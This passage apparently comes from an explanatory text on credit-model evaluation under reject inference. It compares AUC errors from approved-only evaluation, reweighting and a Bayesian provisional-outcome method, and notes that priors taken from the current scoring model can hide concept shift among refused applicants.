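They then used the random sample to check cheaper ways of evaluating a credit model. Evaluating it only on approved loans gave an average AUC error of 0.123, and reweighting those loans gave 0.128. A Bayesian method that assigned provisional outcomes to refused applicants, using prior estimates of their risk, reduced the error to 0.011. But those prior estimates can come from the lender's current scoring model. If they do, and the concept has shifted among refused applicants, the provisional outcomes will repeat the old relation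 between applicants' features and repayment. Only real outcomes from some of those applicants can then reveal the change.
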